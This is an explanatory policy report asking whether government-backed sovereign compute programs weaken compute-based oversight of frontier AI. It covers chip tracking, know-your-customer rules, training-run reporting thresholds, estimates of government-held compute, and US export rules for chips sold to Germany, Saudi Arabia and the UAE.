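# Would many sovereign compute programs undermine compute-based oversight of frontier AI?

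## What compute-based oversight and sovereign compute are

Compute-based oversight means governing artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means both computing power and the machines that supply it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, need tens of thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, and an authority can find and count chips far more easily than it can track software or ideas. The main proposals are to track the chips, require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers, and require developers to report very large training runs.

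Many governments have begun to pay for their own AI computing capacity through sovereign compute programs. The three instruments are mostly designed for private chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers. In a sovereign compute program, a state may be the buyer, operator or developer instead.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor specialized for doing many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips are the best-known examples, and Google and Amazon design their own. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, reports that an H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022 and that a single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's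 peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

A cluster is a set of chips wired together to work as a single system. The chips sit in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the power of a rack in an ordinary data center. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

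A training run is the process in which a model learns from data. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). xAI trained its model Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, using roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. The AI processor in a 2024 iPad Pro, which performs 38 trillion operations per second, would take about 400,000 years to complete the same run.

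Developers spend this much because it works. More compute, together with more data, has consistently produced better models, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at about five times a year since 2020. The hardware follows from a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

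Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to let one go on for more than about nine months. Individual chips have become about 1.6 times faster each year. Together, these two trends would slightly more than double training compute each year, well short of a fivefold increase. By this rough estimate, the number of chips in a frontier run has also had to double every year.

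### Four properties that make compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea of governing AI through this hardware its standard form. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, credit T. Hwang with pointing out the importance of compute in 2018. Their own contribution was to identify four properties that make compute a better target for policy than the other inputs to a model, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

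Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. Satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, show this equipment in rows beside the buildings. However, a builder could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images don't reveal what the chips are computing.

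Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by disconnecting it from the network. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm once it has been published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. A government that takes delivery of chips therefore also gains the power to exclude others from using them.

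Compute is *quantifiable*, unlike the talent of a research team, because chips have published speeds and an inspector can count them. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez 2024) describes an upgrade that added 1,456 H100s to the French government's Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. That is about one-seventieth of the capacity used to train Grok 4, so the same training run would take about seventy times as long on those chips.

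Finally, its *supply chain is concentrated*. Nvidia accounts for more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The main exception is China's Huawei, which accounted for about 6% of the chips in 2025 and has relied on a separate manufacturing chain since US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

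These properties apply best to training. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, and the model's owner can pass copies on. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on the use of AI cannot be enough for the most severe risks. They also acknowledge that training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, that better algorithms lower the compute a given ability requires, and that some narrow models could be dangerous with very little compute.

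### The three instruments

With chip tracking, an authority knows who holds each advanced chip and where it is. In the registry that Sastry and colleagues describe, chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Authorities can also get this information from licenses, inspections or signals from the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats location as a first step, since inspectors usually have to know where chips are to confirm that they are doing harmless work.

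Know-your-customer (KYC) rules take their name from finance, where firms must establish who their clients are and what they intend. In compute oversight, providers of computing power tell the authority who is renting large amounts of it and for what purpose. The rules fill a gap in chip tracking, because most AI development happens on rented chips and a register of owners would not show who rents them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would apply the rules only to users above a set amount of compute.

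Training-run reporting requires developers to tell the authority about any model whose training exceeds a compute threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, required US companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. No publicly known model had reached that threshold when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, but Grok 4 was later trained with about five times that much compute.

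### What governments are building, and why

A sovereign compute program is a government-backed effort to build AI computing capacity under national control. It is one part of "sovereign AI", a looser term that also covers national models and data collections. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a project must have an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment to qualify. The index had one project in January 2023 and 184 projects in 67 countries by the time CNAS published *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* in 2026. Public supercomputers are much older, since governments have built them for science since the middle of the twentieth century.

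Security is one motive. A defense ministry that analyzes military data on a foreign company's cloud has to consider leaks and interference, and Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) add in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that few countries would want an adversary's technology managing their power grid. Foreign law is part of the concern. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds growing unease about this even among American allies. A Canadian government white paper warned in November 2025 that another country's legal claims could threaten Canada's control of its data. Governments may have become more open about such reasons. In 2024, Chavez noticed that very few of those building AI infrastructure mentioned defense or intelligence in public.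 Chatham House, writing at least a year later, calls national security a pressing reason for most countries.

Governments have a related fear of being cut off from foreign technology. Tanner and colleagues trace this fear to export controls, which showed that a supplier country can withhold essential technology. Australia's national science agency has suggested that the country might need its own models if foreign ones were "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants control of the whole system, with no critical part in foreign hands.

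Governments also have more ordinary economic motives. Canada's government believes the country has the researchers and companies to compete but too few computers, and that the shortage could drive those researchers and companies elsewhere. UK Prime Minister Keir Starmer presented a sovereign compute strategy as support for homegrown AI startups, alongside £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

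Governments also worry about language and culture, because developers train the leading models largely on English text, which could affect smaller languages and national memory. In 2023, a test model from Taiwan's national academy was asked for the date of National Day and gave October 1, which is China's. Singapore paid for SEA-LION, a family of models for eleven Southeast Asian languages, but trained it on Amazon's cloud, so this aim at least does not require a government to own the hardware.

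Few of these aims require a frontier model. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, while other countries focus on particular fields. The aim of escaping foreign law and foreign suppliers affects oversight more directly, because an outside authority would rely on both to oversee a data center in another country.

### Three types of program

For oversight, the most important difference among sovereign programs is the operator, the organization that runs the data center day to day or sells computing services from it. The reason is legal. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a state can claim jurisdiction over its nationals abroad, including companies, as well as over what happens on its territory. A data center may therefore answer to two governments, but a government's claim gives it actual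 control only if it can enforce the claim or the company cooperates.

A **state-run machine** is a computer that a government body or a public research center owns and operates. One example is Jean Zay, which the French government owns. Outsiders use it too. The American company Hugging Face and other organizations trained the multilingual model Bloom there.

A **domestically run machine** has public funding, but a company from the same country operates it. One example is HUMAIN, the company building Saudi Arabia's AI infrastructure, though it is close to the state-run type because the state owns it through the Public Investment Fund.

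In a **foreign-run sovereign cloud**, a foreign cloud company operates capacity that it reserves for a government. Amazon launched one, the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, in January 2026, according to *$100B sovereign AI boom* by the investment research firm Sacra. The parent company is American even if the servers are in Europe. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports on a guide that graded seven large cloud companies on how much control they leave to the customer; none had an answer to the CLOUD Act.

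A project can fit more than one of these types. The consortium behind Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, includes the Emirati company G42 as well as OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, according to the trade news site Forkast.

### The worry and the opposing view

Sovereign programs add operators, and some of the new ones are above the domestic law that would have to bind them. A regulator can fine a cloud company, but it is much less clear what it could do to a ministry of its own government, let alone a foreign one. Sastry and colleagues say that spreading computing capacity to many states could make it harder to coordinate internationally on its responsible use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that chip-importing countries will resist arrangements that give exporting countries leverage over them.

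Those who are less worried note that a government building its own data center still has to buy chips, usually from the same few companies as everyone else. Tanner and colleagues conclude that independence at every layer of AI is structurally infeasible for almost any country. States can also agree to limits by treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they accept controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves, and Sastry and colleagues cite this as a precedent for governing a technology through its inputs. A similar agreement on AI could cover governments' chips as well as companies' chips.

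## How much AI compute governments control

None of the main public datasets measures how much AI compute governments control. CNAS counts government-backed projects, large and small. Epoch AI estimates which companies own and use the world's AI chips, and has classified a sample of large clusters as public or private. Together, these sources suggest that governments hold a small share of the total, and that this share has shrunk since 2019. Their total capacity is growing, however. Several government-backed machines are already large enough to train a model that exceeds the compute thresholds set in law, although the leading AI companies use far more compute.

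### Projects and money

CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects, updated in August 2026 with data up to June, lists 185 projects. A project qualifies if it has public investment in domestic compute, models or data. About 109 of the projects (59%) are infrastructure, which includes data centers, supercomputers, chip clusters and programs that give researchers access to them. Another 32% are models and 9% are data collections. Infrastructure has also grown fastest since the middle of 2024. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

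The number of projects is a poor guide to capacity because projects vary widely in size. The University of Cape Town is using a grant of about $4.2 million to set up a shared computing center for African researchers. An extension to a French supercomputer in Montpellier has 112 AMD chips. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, which Oracle operates for the emirate's government, has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the previous generation.

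Spending is much more concentrated among countries than projects are. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of the investment that CNAS could find in public documents, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. CNAS warns that these totals do not measure deployed capital, since they combine announced roadmaps, signed contracts and budgets already spent.

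Even a firm budget may buy few chips. The Abu Dhabi cloud has a listed budget of $3.54 billion and 4,000 chips. If each chip cost $68,000, twice the H100's launch price, the total would be about $270 million, less than a tenth of the budget. The rest presumably pays for software, services, buildings and power, or for chips the government has not yet disclosed.

American companies supply most of the hardware. More than three-fifths of all projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those projects involve at least one American company. Nvidia provides the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The true share is probably higher, since some entries, such as one for a planned supercomputer in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, do not specify the chips.

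Projects with no disclosed foreign partner make up a growing share of the CNAS index, which could be a sign of growing independence, but such projects may still depend on foreign chips. Their share rose from 31% when CNAS first released the index in April 2026 to 37% in August, and they made up about half of the projects CNAS had added since January. All the partners in the entry for A.X K1, a South Korean language model, are Korean, yet the developer trained it on Nvidia H200s. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China that could do without American technology in the near term.

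The index does not cover the United States or China, which together have 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, according to CNAS. Comparing other governments' efforts with the world total therefore requires another source.

### Who owns and uses the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

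That leaves about 24% for everyone else, which is a rough upper limit on the share that governments outside China can own. Their actual share must be far lower, because the remainder also includes specialized cloud companies such as CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI, universities and thousands of ordinary firms. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip sales up to the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the remainder is just under 5 million. xAI's two data centers in Memphis account for more than half a million of those.

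The ownership data cover chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. They miss some owners, and Epoch AI did not count chips smuggled into China or capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Governments are not a separate category. If a hyperscaler owns the chips in a foreign-run sovereign cloud, they fall within the 71%, even though a government has reserved them.

The companies that own compute are also not always the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million, and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 0.6 million. These estimates are quite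 uncertain, and the 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

The five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little under two-fifths of the roughly 16 million that were probably in operation at the time. According to Epoch AI, users of the rest included smaller language-model developers and companies that run openly available models, and some chips ran non-language applications such as recommender systems and biology. Governments were not the main users. The user data are narrower than the ownership data, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only the largest US developers so far. Its estimates are based on power capacity and spending, with some guesswork about which chips each company has.

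Only the cluster data separate public from private owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and 2025. It classes a machine as public if a government body or university owned it, and as mixed if it had owners from both sectors or if a government paid more than 25% of the cost of a private project. In 2019, the largest machine was Summit, a US Department of Energy computer with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025, the largest was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance.

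Over those six years, the private share of computing capacity rose from about 40% to 80%. As of May 2025, Epoch AI puts the public share at 9% (90% interval 5% to 16%) and the mixed share at 11% (5% to 18%). Sovereign programs fall into both categories (Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN counts as mixed), so the combined share of about 20% is the nearest thing to an estimate of government-backed capacity.

The true figure is probably lower. The sample covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute, and governments publish details of their computers much more readily than companies do. Classified machines may be an exception, since no public dataset can cover them well. The public category also includes the US government's own computers, which are not usually considered a sovereign program. The largest of these, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had less than a quarter of Colossus's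 performance in May 2025. Its performance would be less than a thirtieth of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center today.

Governments' share of AI compute has fallen because companies have added capacity faster, although governments have kept building. The total computing power of public clusters has grown by a factor of about 1.8 a year, compared with 2.7 for private clusters. At 1.8 times a year, public capacity grows about 34-fold in six years. This absolute growth matters more than the share for compute thresholds, because a threshold is a fixed number of operations.

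### How many chips it takes to cross a threshold

The number of chips needed to reach a compute threshold in a given time is the threshold divided by the number of operations one chip can complete in that time. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, or 40% of that peak, it performs 4×10^14 operations per second, which adds up to about 3.1×10^21 operations over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

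10^25 ÷ (3.1×10^21) ≈ 3,200 chips

10^26 ÷ (3.1×10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's executive order set one at 10^26. At $34,000 each, 3,200 H100s cost about $110 million and 32,000 cost about $1.1 billion, before networking, buildings and power. Many governments outside the ten largest spenders could therefore afford enough chips to reach 10^25, but few have disclosed budgets that would cover 10^26.

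The clearest existing case is JUPITER, a state-run machine at the Jülich research center in western Germany and the fastest supercomputer in Europe. EuroHPC JU, in *JUPITER Launching Europe's Exascale Era* (2025), and the trade news site insideHPC, in *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025), both report that it has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines an AI chip of the H100's generation with a conventional processor. On the assumptions above, together they perform about 8.3×10^23 operations a day and would reach 10^25 in 12 days and 10^26 in about four months.

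The assumed speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip is somewhat low. It gives JUPITER a peak of 24×10^18 operations per second, whereas insideHPC reports more than 40×10^18 for AI applications and EuroHPC JU reports up to 80×10^18. Ratings vary because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. At 40×10^18 and the same 40% utilization, the run to 10^26 operations would take 72 days. Utilization could also be lower, and at 20% and the original speed, the run would take eight months.

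In either case, JUPITER's operators would have to turn away the scientists who share the machine until the run ended. This makes a run of 10^26 FLOP unlikely in normal times, but a run of 10^25 FLOP would need only a quarter of the chips for about seven weeks.

The same calculation gives very different results for other government-backed machines. In the table, Nvidia's Blackwell chips peak at 2.5×10^15 operations per second, the value Epoch AI uses for the GB200 and GB300 in its cluster data.

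| Machine | Type | Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | State-run | about 24,000 GH200 | 12 days | 4 months |
| Upgrade to Jean Zay, France | State-run | 1,456 H100 | 6.5 months | 5.4 years |
| HUMAIN's first phase, Saudi Arabia (as planned) | Domestically run | 18,000 GB300 | 6 days | 2 months |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Foreign-run | about 4,000 Blackwell | 1 month | 9.5 months |

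If nine months is the practical limit for a training run, all four could reach 10^25 using their full capacity. Two could reach 10^26, and the Abu Dhabi cloud would come close. Most of the smaller machines in the CNAS index could reach neither. Poland's Helios, with 464 Nvidia chips, would need about 20 months to reach 10^25.

### What a national model has actually used

A machine's capacity limits which models a country can train on it. The best evidence of what governments have done with such machines comes from South Korea, whose Ministry of Science and ICT funds several companies to build national language models. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, developed A.X K1 under this program. The company bought the chips itself, so in this case the government sponsored the work but did not operate the machine.

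Analysts can estimate a model's training compute without knowing anything about the hardware. They need the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model, and the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple rule:

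training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 33 billion of them for any given token, and only these active parameters count towards the estimate of training compute. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives a training set of about 10 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 33×10^9 × 10^13, or about 2×10^24 FLOP.

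We can check this estimate against SK Telecom's own plan, which was to run 1,024 H200s for 75 days at 3.84×10^14 operations per second each. That comes to 2.5×10^24 FLOP, and the two estimates differ by less than 30%. The planned speed per chip is very close to the 4×10^14 used in the JUPITER calculations, which suggests that those assumptions are reasonable.

A.X K1 thus used about a fifth of the compute needed to cross the 10^25 threshold. Its successor, A.X K2, used less because it has the same number of active parameters but was trained on only about 8.5 trillion tokens, using 512 newer B200s over about 70 days, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). SK Telecom had collected 16.2 trillion candidate tokens but lacked the compute and time to use them all. Another Korean sovereign model, Upstage's Solar Open 2, has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion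 tokens, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

The frontier is harder to measure because leading companies no longer publish their training compute. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated is still Grok 4's, at 5×10^26 FLOP. More recent figures come from outside observers. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 1.3×10^27 FLOP for models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The commenter assumes a three-month run on 300 megawatts of chips, or about 200,000 H100s, at 40% utilization and with 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's speed. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure for 2026 and projects 2×10^28 for 2028. These are educated guesses about what the hardware allowed, but they fit the trend of fivefold growth a year.

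| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 | 9×10^23 | one-eleventh |
| A.X K2 | 1.7×10^24 | one-sixth |
| A.X K1 | 2×10^24 | one-fifth |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 50 times |
| Largest models of 2026 | about 1.3×10^27 | 130 times |

The largest models of 2026 used about 650 times as much compute as A.X K1. If compute grows fivefold a year, A.X K1 is four years behind them. JUPITER would need more than four years to complete a training run as large as one of theirs, or about two and a half years at the higher speed insideHPC reports.

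The gap in quality is smaller than the gap in compute. SK Telecom reports that A.X K2 beats its predecessor across the board, by more than 30 percentage points on some tests, despite the smaller training run. The company attributes this to better data and a more efficient design. Upstage reports that Solar Open 2 essentially matches a Chinese model more than six times its size on a test of Korean office work. Both developers ran their own evaluations and compared their models with other openly available ones, not with the best commercial systems. The results still suggest that national models can improve considerably while staying well below any threshold.

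South Korea is also among the more ambitious countries. CNAS counts 21 government-backed projects that train a model from scratch below the frontier, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Most countries with a model project instead take an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and adapt it with local data at a fraction of the cost.

### What national capacity is enough for

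How useful a national stock of chips is depends on what the government wants to do with it. Anton Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* (2025) distinguishes four possible goals. A country may want enough compute to run AI at home for a few sensitive uses, such as managing a power grid or handling secret data. It may want to run all the AI its economy needs, so that no supplier can interrupt the service. It may want to train specialized models, such as military ones. Or it may want to train frontier models.

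Leicht, a policy analyst who works with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that each goal calls for different chips and different data centers. Older or specialized chips may be enough to run finished models, but training needs the newest ones. Sensitive uses need protection against spies and saboteurs. A government therefore has to choose its goal before it buys chips. Most national projects in 2025 aimed for between 100,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years, and Leicht places them in a "No Man's Land". They had no plan for ambitious training, few special security measures and no estimate of how much AI their economies would use.

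However, this range is very high relative to legal thresholds. On the same assumptions as before, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and 500,000 would do so in six. The chips would have to work as a single system, and national totals often cover several sites, but a cluster of about 33,000 H100s could still reach 10^26 FLOP in about three months. A stockpile that Leicht considers too small to serve a strategy would therefore be more than enough to train a model that the law treats as among the most powerful.

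The upper end of the range would cover a single training run at 2026 scale. With 500,000 H100s, a developer could perform 1.3×10^27 operations in about 75 days. Competing at the frontier takes more compute, because the final run is only part of the work. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and the other half to serve customers. Epoch AI had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

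Frontier compute also keeps growing while a country builds its own, and later figures support Leicht on this point. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it quadruples again in 2026, the company will end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents, 14 times the upper end of Leicht's range.

Leicht also considers the possibility that a country could become an "AI oil state" and sell computing power to the rest of the world. By analogy with oil, he suggests this would take about 5% of global supply. He thinks very few countries could do this, though he expected the United Arab Emirates to and thought Saudi Arabia might. He found it plausible that the Emirates would have about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s, perhaps 5% to 10% of global supply.

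This now looks too generous for the near term. The world's stock tripled to about 20 million in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If so, two million would be about 3% of the total at the end of 2026. Broadcom, which builds Google's AI chips, shipped that much in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its leading model, Fable 5, and foreign users lost access. In response, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a serious attempt at a sovereign frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years. Between $275 billion and $300 billion would pay for 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centers, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Salaries and other staff costs would take $65 billion, and another $80 billion would compensate voters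 and industries that might otherwise turn against the project.

Leicht says his numbers might be off by a lot but should be of the right order of magnitude. Three million Blackwell chips are about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, some 300 times JUPITER's capacity. He thinks no single country could afford this, so he proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, with room for others. The coalition would have to buy the chips from Nvidia, probably over the US government's opposition.

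Until its own data centers were ready, the coalition would take over existing government supercomputers and rent whatever other capacity it could find. The sector data suggest that this would be a modest start. The EU's AI supercomputers in Pilz and colleagues' sample had a combined capacity of 50,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. Their estimate of the sample's coverage implies that the true total was five to ten times as high, which was still well below what OpenAI alone used at the end of that year. That total also included company-owned machines.

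Leicht sees little point in the cheaper option of staying a few months behind the frontier. If the United States cuts off access to its best models, having slightly weaker ones will not protect a country, and if it doesn't, the country would do better to import the American models. This argument is strong for a government that wants to be safe from a cutoff, but weaker for the more modest aims that most governments have, such as models for a national language or for secret data. Leicht concedes that a domestic developer has advantages where frontier performance doesn't matter.

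A developer a year or two behind the leading companies would still cross the legal thresholds. Training compute is growing fivefold each year, so a developer one year behind the largest models of 2026 would use about 2.6×10^26 FLOP, and one two years behind would use about 5×10^25. The developer two years behind could not compete with the leading companies, but its training compute would still be five times the EU's threshold.

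## Tracking chips sold to governments

Outside China, a government that wants a large AI cluster almost always has to buy American chips, so the US government is in the best position to track them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, is responsible for doing so. A chip bound for a national data center is sold, in some cases licensed for export, then delivered and installed. Someone may later check that it is still there, and its owner may eventually resell or transfer it.

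Governments tend to announce their machines, which makes the early steps easier to follow. The later steps are harder because BIS cannot enter another government's buildings without permission and has few ways to punish a ministry.

### The sale

A chipmaker knows who ordered its chips, but the buyer is often a server maker that sells them in complete machines, so the first invoice may not name the final owner. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

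A state purchase usually leaves a longer public record, but a defense ministry may publish nothing, and BIS would then depend on the seller's records. The registry of transfers that Sastry and colleagues describe would help if sellers also had to report the chips they deliver to governments.

### The export license

A seller applying for an export license tells the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who will receive the chips, where, how many and for what purpose before shipping them. Whether a seller needs a license depends mainly on the destination. The current rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It restores license requirements for countries in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS puts countries in these groups because of national security concerns,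 missile technology concerns or arms embargoes. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in D:4.

The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries "higher-than-normal". Suppliers there do not need a license to ship to qualifying customers with headquarters in the United States, but they must report the shipment.

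Two sovereign programs in the same country can therefore get different treatment, depending on the operator.

| Program | Operator | License for new Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | German research center | Not normally required |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | State-owned Saudi company | Required |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Oracle | Required |
| State-run machine in Malaysia (hypothetical) | Malaysian government | Required |
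| Foreign-run sovereign cloud in Malaysia (hypothetical) | American cloud company | Probably not required, but the exporter reports |

Licensing normally gives BIS no information about chips sold to Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia or most of Europe. These are wealthy countries with serious plans for sovereign AI, and some would belong to the coalition that Leicht thinks should build a frontier model.

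The one exception is that a seller needs a license for any country, including Germany, if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule sets the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Under the assumptions used for JUPITER, a cluster of that size would need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

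The license requirement can also arise after delivery, for example if a government buys chips for its own scientists and later rents the machine to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers such a change of use even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

### Limits by country and their repeal

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited national stockpiles directly. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, faced no national limit. Arms-embargoed countries such as China could expect to be refused licenses.

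The rule gave every other country an allocation of 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its allocation by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Data center operators with special approval had separate allowances, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count toward the allocation. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Poland were in this middle group.

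These limits were tight compared with national ambitions, since most of the projects Leicht reviewed in 2025 aimed for at least twice the basic allocation. But they still allowed training runs large enough to reach the legal thresholds. A country that put its whole basic allocation into one cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

The limits never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether that announcement was itself a rule. The GAO decided on May 12, 2026 that it was. Federal agencies must submit a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and BIS had not submitted the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury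 (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in force and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case.

Exporters were also unsure which older requirements still applied. On May 31, BIS confirmed that a 2023 requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The November rule resolved the uncertainty by rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its limits by country.

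The offer of a larger allocation in return for an agreement between governments also disappeared. According to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026), BIS had sent a replacement called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review in February 2026. None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule makes large exports depend on such an agreement. The United States has instead negotiated with individual countries, most prominently in the Gulf.

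### Conditions on chips for the Gulf states

In May 2025, the United States and the Emirates signed an agreement on AI. According to a White House fact sheet, the Emirates would invest in data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home, and bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers in the Emirates, so on that point the agreement favors foreign-run sites over state-run ones.

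In November 2025, the Commerce Department went further toward national control by authorizing the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. The authorization depends on strict security and reporting requirements, but the department's announcement did not specify them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies must report only where the chips are or also who uses them. At 40% utilization, 35,000 GB300s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days.

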